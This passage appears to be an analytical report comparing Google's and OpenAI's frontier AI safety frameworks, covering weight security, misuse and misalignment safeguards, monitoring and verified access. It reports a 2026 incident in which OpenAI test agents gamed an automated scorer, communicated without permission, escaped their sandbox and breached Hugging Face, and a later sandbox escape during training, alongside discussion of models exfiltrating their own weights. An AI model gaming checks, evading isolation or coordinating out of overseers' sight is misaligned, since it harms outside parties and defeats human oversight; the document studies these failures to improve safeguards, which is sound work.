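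Google gives similar reasons for its manipulation threshold, where it expects harm to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself. It therefore recommends 2+ for all three misuse thresholds, though its reasons differ when a threshold names an actor.

Google recommends stronger security for models that reach its two AI research thresholds. It argues that anyone with such a model and enough computing power, including a thief, could soon use it to reach capabilities far beyond those in its other thresholds. It therefore considers exceptional security worthwhile even if it substantially hinders innovation. At Level 3, where a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, the measures may include preventing any one person from reaching the weights alone. At Level 4, where a model could replace any of Google's AI research teams, they may also include isolating the weights and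 strengthening data centre security.

A model could also steal its own weights by copying them out of the company, and Google says that its security measures protect against this. Google acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale specifically for this risk, but considers the scale the most useful reference available. A model that tried to copy itself would already be running inside the data centre, so classes based on human attackers may be a poor guide to what it could do.

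Google can also approve a model with weaker security than it recommends if the model is at least as well protected as other models with similar capabilities, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If every other developer of such models stopped at level 2, Google could do the same without departing from its framework. Google says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole industry follows them.

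### Malicious users and misaligned models

Protecting the weights doesn't stop people from misusing a model through the developer's own products, or stop the model from doing harm by itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate safeguards for these two dangers. The safeguards against a misaligned model have to work even when every user is honest.

| Threshold | Security controls | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
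|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Required | Before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity, High | Required | For external release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement, High | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Any category, Critical | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified controls that meet a Critical standard | As for security controls | Not listed separately |

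The High threshold for biology is the only one that names an actor, and its safeguards on use address only malicious users. The High threshold for cybersecurity names no actor and requires safeguards against both malicious users and the model itself, because one of the risks listed with it is that a model escapes its restrictions. But leaving out the actor doesn't always broaden the safeguards, since the High threshold for self-improvement also names no actor and requires only security controls.

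OpenAI also plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in any category, including biology, and can carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction. A model that helped novices make a weapon could then need both kinds of safeguard, but only if it could also act without direction.

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. The reason is clearest in cybersecurity, where a model that can break into many hardened systems might also be able to break into the one it runs on. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

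METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, when it could sabotage research or exfiltrate its weights. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before anyone uses the results.

People can also do harm with unreleased models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that a company's researchers often work with versions that have no guardrails, which a malicious employee could misuse. Safeguards during development can therefore protect against both people and the models themselves.

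Google requires safeguards on a model's use at a later stage. For its misuse thresholds, including the one for cyberattacks, they are required only when Google releases the model outside the company. For its research thresholds and its threshold for stealth and situational awareness, they are also required for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Google says it applies protections during training where appropriate, but if a model met only the cyber threshold, the only firm requirement inside the company would be to protect the weights adequately.

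### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability to exploit software flaws, using ExploitGym, a set of challenges it later gave to Astra. According to Transformer, the models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI published a technical report in August, at the same time as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation.

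According to Shivam's summary of the findings, *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Their original aim was to cheat on the test. Many of the agents treated their tasks as impossible, so they looked for other ways to obtain the answers or make the automated scorer accept a false one. They also divided up the work. While it was active, one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on their message board.

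No malicious user was involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called the agents' conduct evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI blamed the breach on agents that gamed the test, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place.

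OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised activity in May and blocked the access that allowed it, but agents continued to reach the internet through June. In early July, the agents' heavy use of an internal service caused an outage. The people who dealt with it didn't know about the message board or realise why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI has since admitted that these early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

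OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, restricted it to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers used AI models to analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this analysis "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months but in less depth, so outsiders know least about the weeks when OpenAI might have prevented the breach.

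### Would either kind of threshold have led to precautions in time?

If OpenAI's cyber threshold had concerned help to novices, models this capable would very probably have met it, and OpenAI would have had to take precautions against users, such as refusing harmful requests and closing accounts. But the only users in the test were OpenAI's evaluators, who had reduced the safeguards on purpose. A threshold about novices would have given them little reason to watch the agents.

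OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, with its warning about models that escape their restrictions, fits the incident much better. In January 2026, about six months before the breach, Altman had already said that forthcoming updates to Codex, OpenAI's coding system, would be the first to reach this level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*.

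The warning did not lead OpenAI to put safeguards in the right place. OpenAI explained in August that it had focused its monitoring on frontier models in internal use and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by earning rewards for its actions. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

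At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment only for *large-scale internal deployment*. A company could regard a test, even one with more than a thousand agents, as development rather than deployment. It could then correctly identify the danger of a model escaping, rate the model High, and still have no explicit duty under this rule to guard against an escape during the test.

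The Critical threshold applies during development, but OpenAI first warned about it weeks after the breach. That warning concerned Astra, which Help Net Security reports was not involved in the breach.

Timing is also a problem, and rewording the threshold cannot solve it. Thorough elicitation usually means giving a model tools and reducing its safeguards. If the developer waits for the result before adding protection, the model may be at its most dangerous during the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but was not fully using them where it needed them.

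OpenAI has since adopted a rule that applies before it knows a test's result. It monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. This is effectively another threshold that names no threat actor, and it is practical because the company only has to compare a new model with an old one. Software examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to other AI systems, which alert staff to serious ones. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

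When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new safeguards, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff would have had time to investigate and pause the agents before the breach. However, a replay is an easier test than a new incident because OpenAI improved the system knowing what had happened. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

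### Defenders need the same abilities

A different drawback of a cyber threshold that names no attacker is that it also covers defenders' work. Defenders find unknown flaws and build exploits for them to show that the flaws are real and how urgently they need fixing.

GPT-6 Cyber, the model that OpenAI rated Critical in November, shows how closely offensive and defensive uses overlap. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. Results like these are evidence that a model meets the exploit part of the Critical threshold, but they also helped make widely used software safer.

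If a developer responds to the threshold by blocking cyber work for everyone, defenders lose a useful tool. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra's cyber functions will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. ITPro reports that OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Blocking defenders would therefore leave them less time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

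Even if a threshold named an attacker, safeguards would still have to distinguish attackers from legitimate users who need similar help. A model that helps a novice attack a network may also help a school's only technician test one. The problem is smaller in biology, because far fewer people have a legitimate need to create a dangerous pathogen than to look for flaws in software.

The objection therefore applies better to safeguards that treat every user alike, which OpenAI's framework doesn't require. The measures it lists for the High cyber threshold include contributing to better policies and tools for defence. In January, Altman said that OpenAI would first restrict its coding products to prevent cybercrime and later put more emphasis on helping people fix vulnerabilities.

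### Access by verified identity

OpenAI restricts the most dangerous functions to users it has approved, to help defenders without giving everyone the same abilities. In September, it released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and was due to add subscribers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers.

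OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Cyber, offering it only to selected customers of Daybreak Red. This access tier is for authorised security work, such as developing exploits and testing a client's defences by attacking them. OpenAI planned to extend the model to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

This reintroduces the actor that the threshold left out. OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical by looking at what the model can do, then decides who may use that ability by looking at the customer. But a threshold usually describes people by their skill or resources, while an access programme has to judge their identity and purpose. For example, experts are the people a model might dangerously assist under OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, but they are the intended customers of Daybreak Red.

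Checking customers has some practical advantages over naming an actor in the threshold. OpenAI can act without first estimating how much every type of attacker would gain from a model. It can also approve or remove customers without changing the model's rating.

Verifying who someone is doesn't show what they will do. An employee of an approved security firm could misuse the model, or a criminal could take over the employee's account. Verification may also favour large organisations. A volunteer who alone maintains widely used software may need the model as much as a bank does, but could find it harder to prove a professional purpose. A developer that makes its checks easier to pass will help more such defenders but also increase the risk of admitting attackers.

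Identity checks also don't address the other dangers in this threat model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without an account. In the Hugging Face incident, everyone with authorised access worked for the developer, and the agents still broke into another company. OpenAI therefore combined restricted access with other protections for Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions stricter isolation, monitoring and the encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

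Who will use a model can also matter before the developer has tested it against its thresholds. Google may skip its usual assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a threshold. With such testers, Google relies on their being few and trusted, without first establishing how dangerous the model is.

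### Safeguards for each stage of development

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a different way to organise the company's safeguards. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what it can access.

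The biggest change from the 2025 framework is that OpenAI now relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training and testing, because it is less certain then that the model will behave as intended. In the 2025 framework, the safeguards against misalignment for a High cyber model began with large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape so that it can find weaknesses. These protections would cover a test like the one in July, and they apply whether or not a malicious user is present.

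The November account is also broader than the guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September. Those covered only the reinforcement learning stage of training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The November account also covers models that OpenAI's employees use for practical work, which may need access to the internet, internal messages and computer code. Isolating these models is less useful, so OpenAI relies more on their alignment and on controls over what they can do. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

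OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to create its own way to shut them down.

An incident on 20 September had already tested some of these ideas, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Isolation had failed again, but this time the company was monitoring the model. One incident isn't enough to show that monitoring would work against a model that tried harder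 to conceal its actions.

OpenAI has also agreed to let outside evaluators examine its internal safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.
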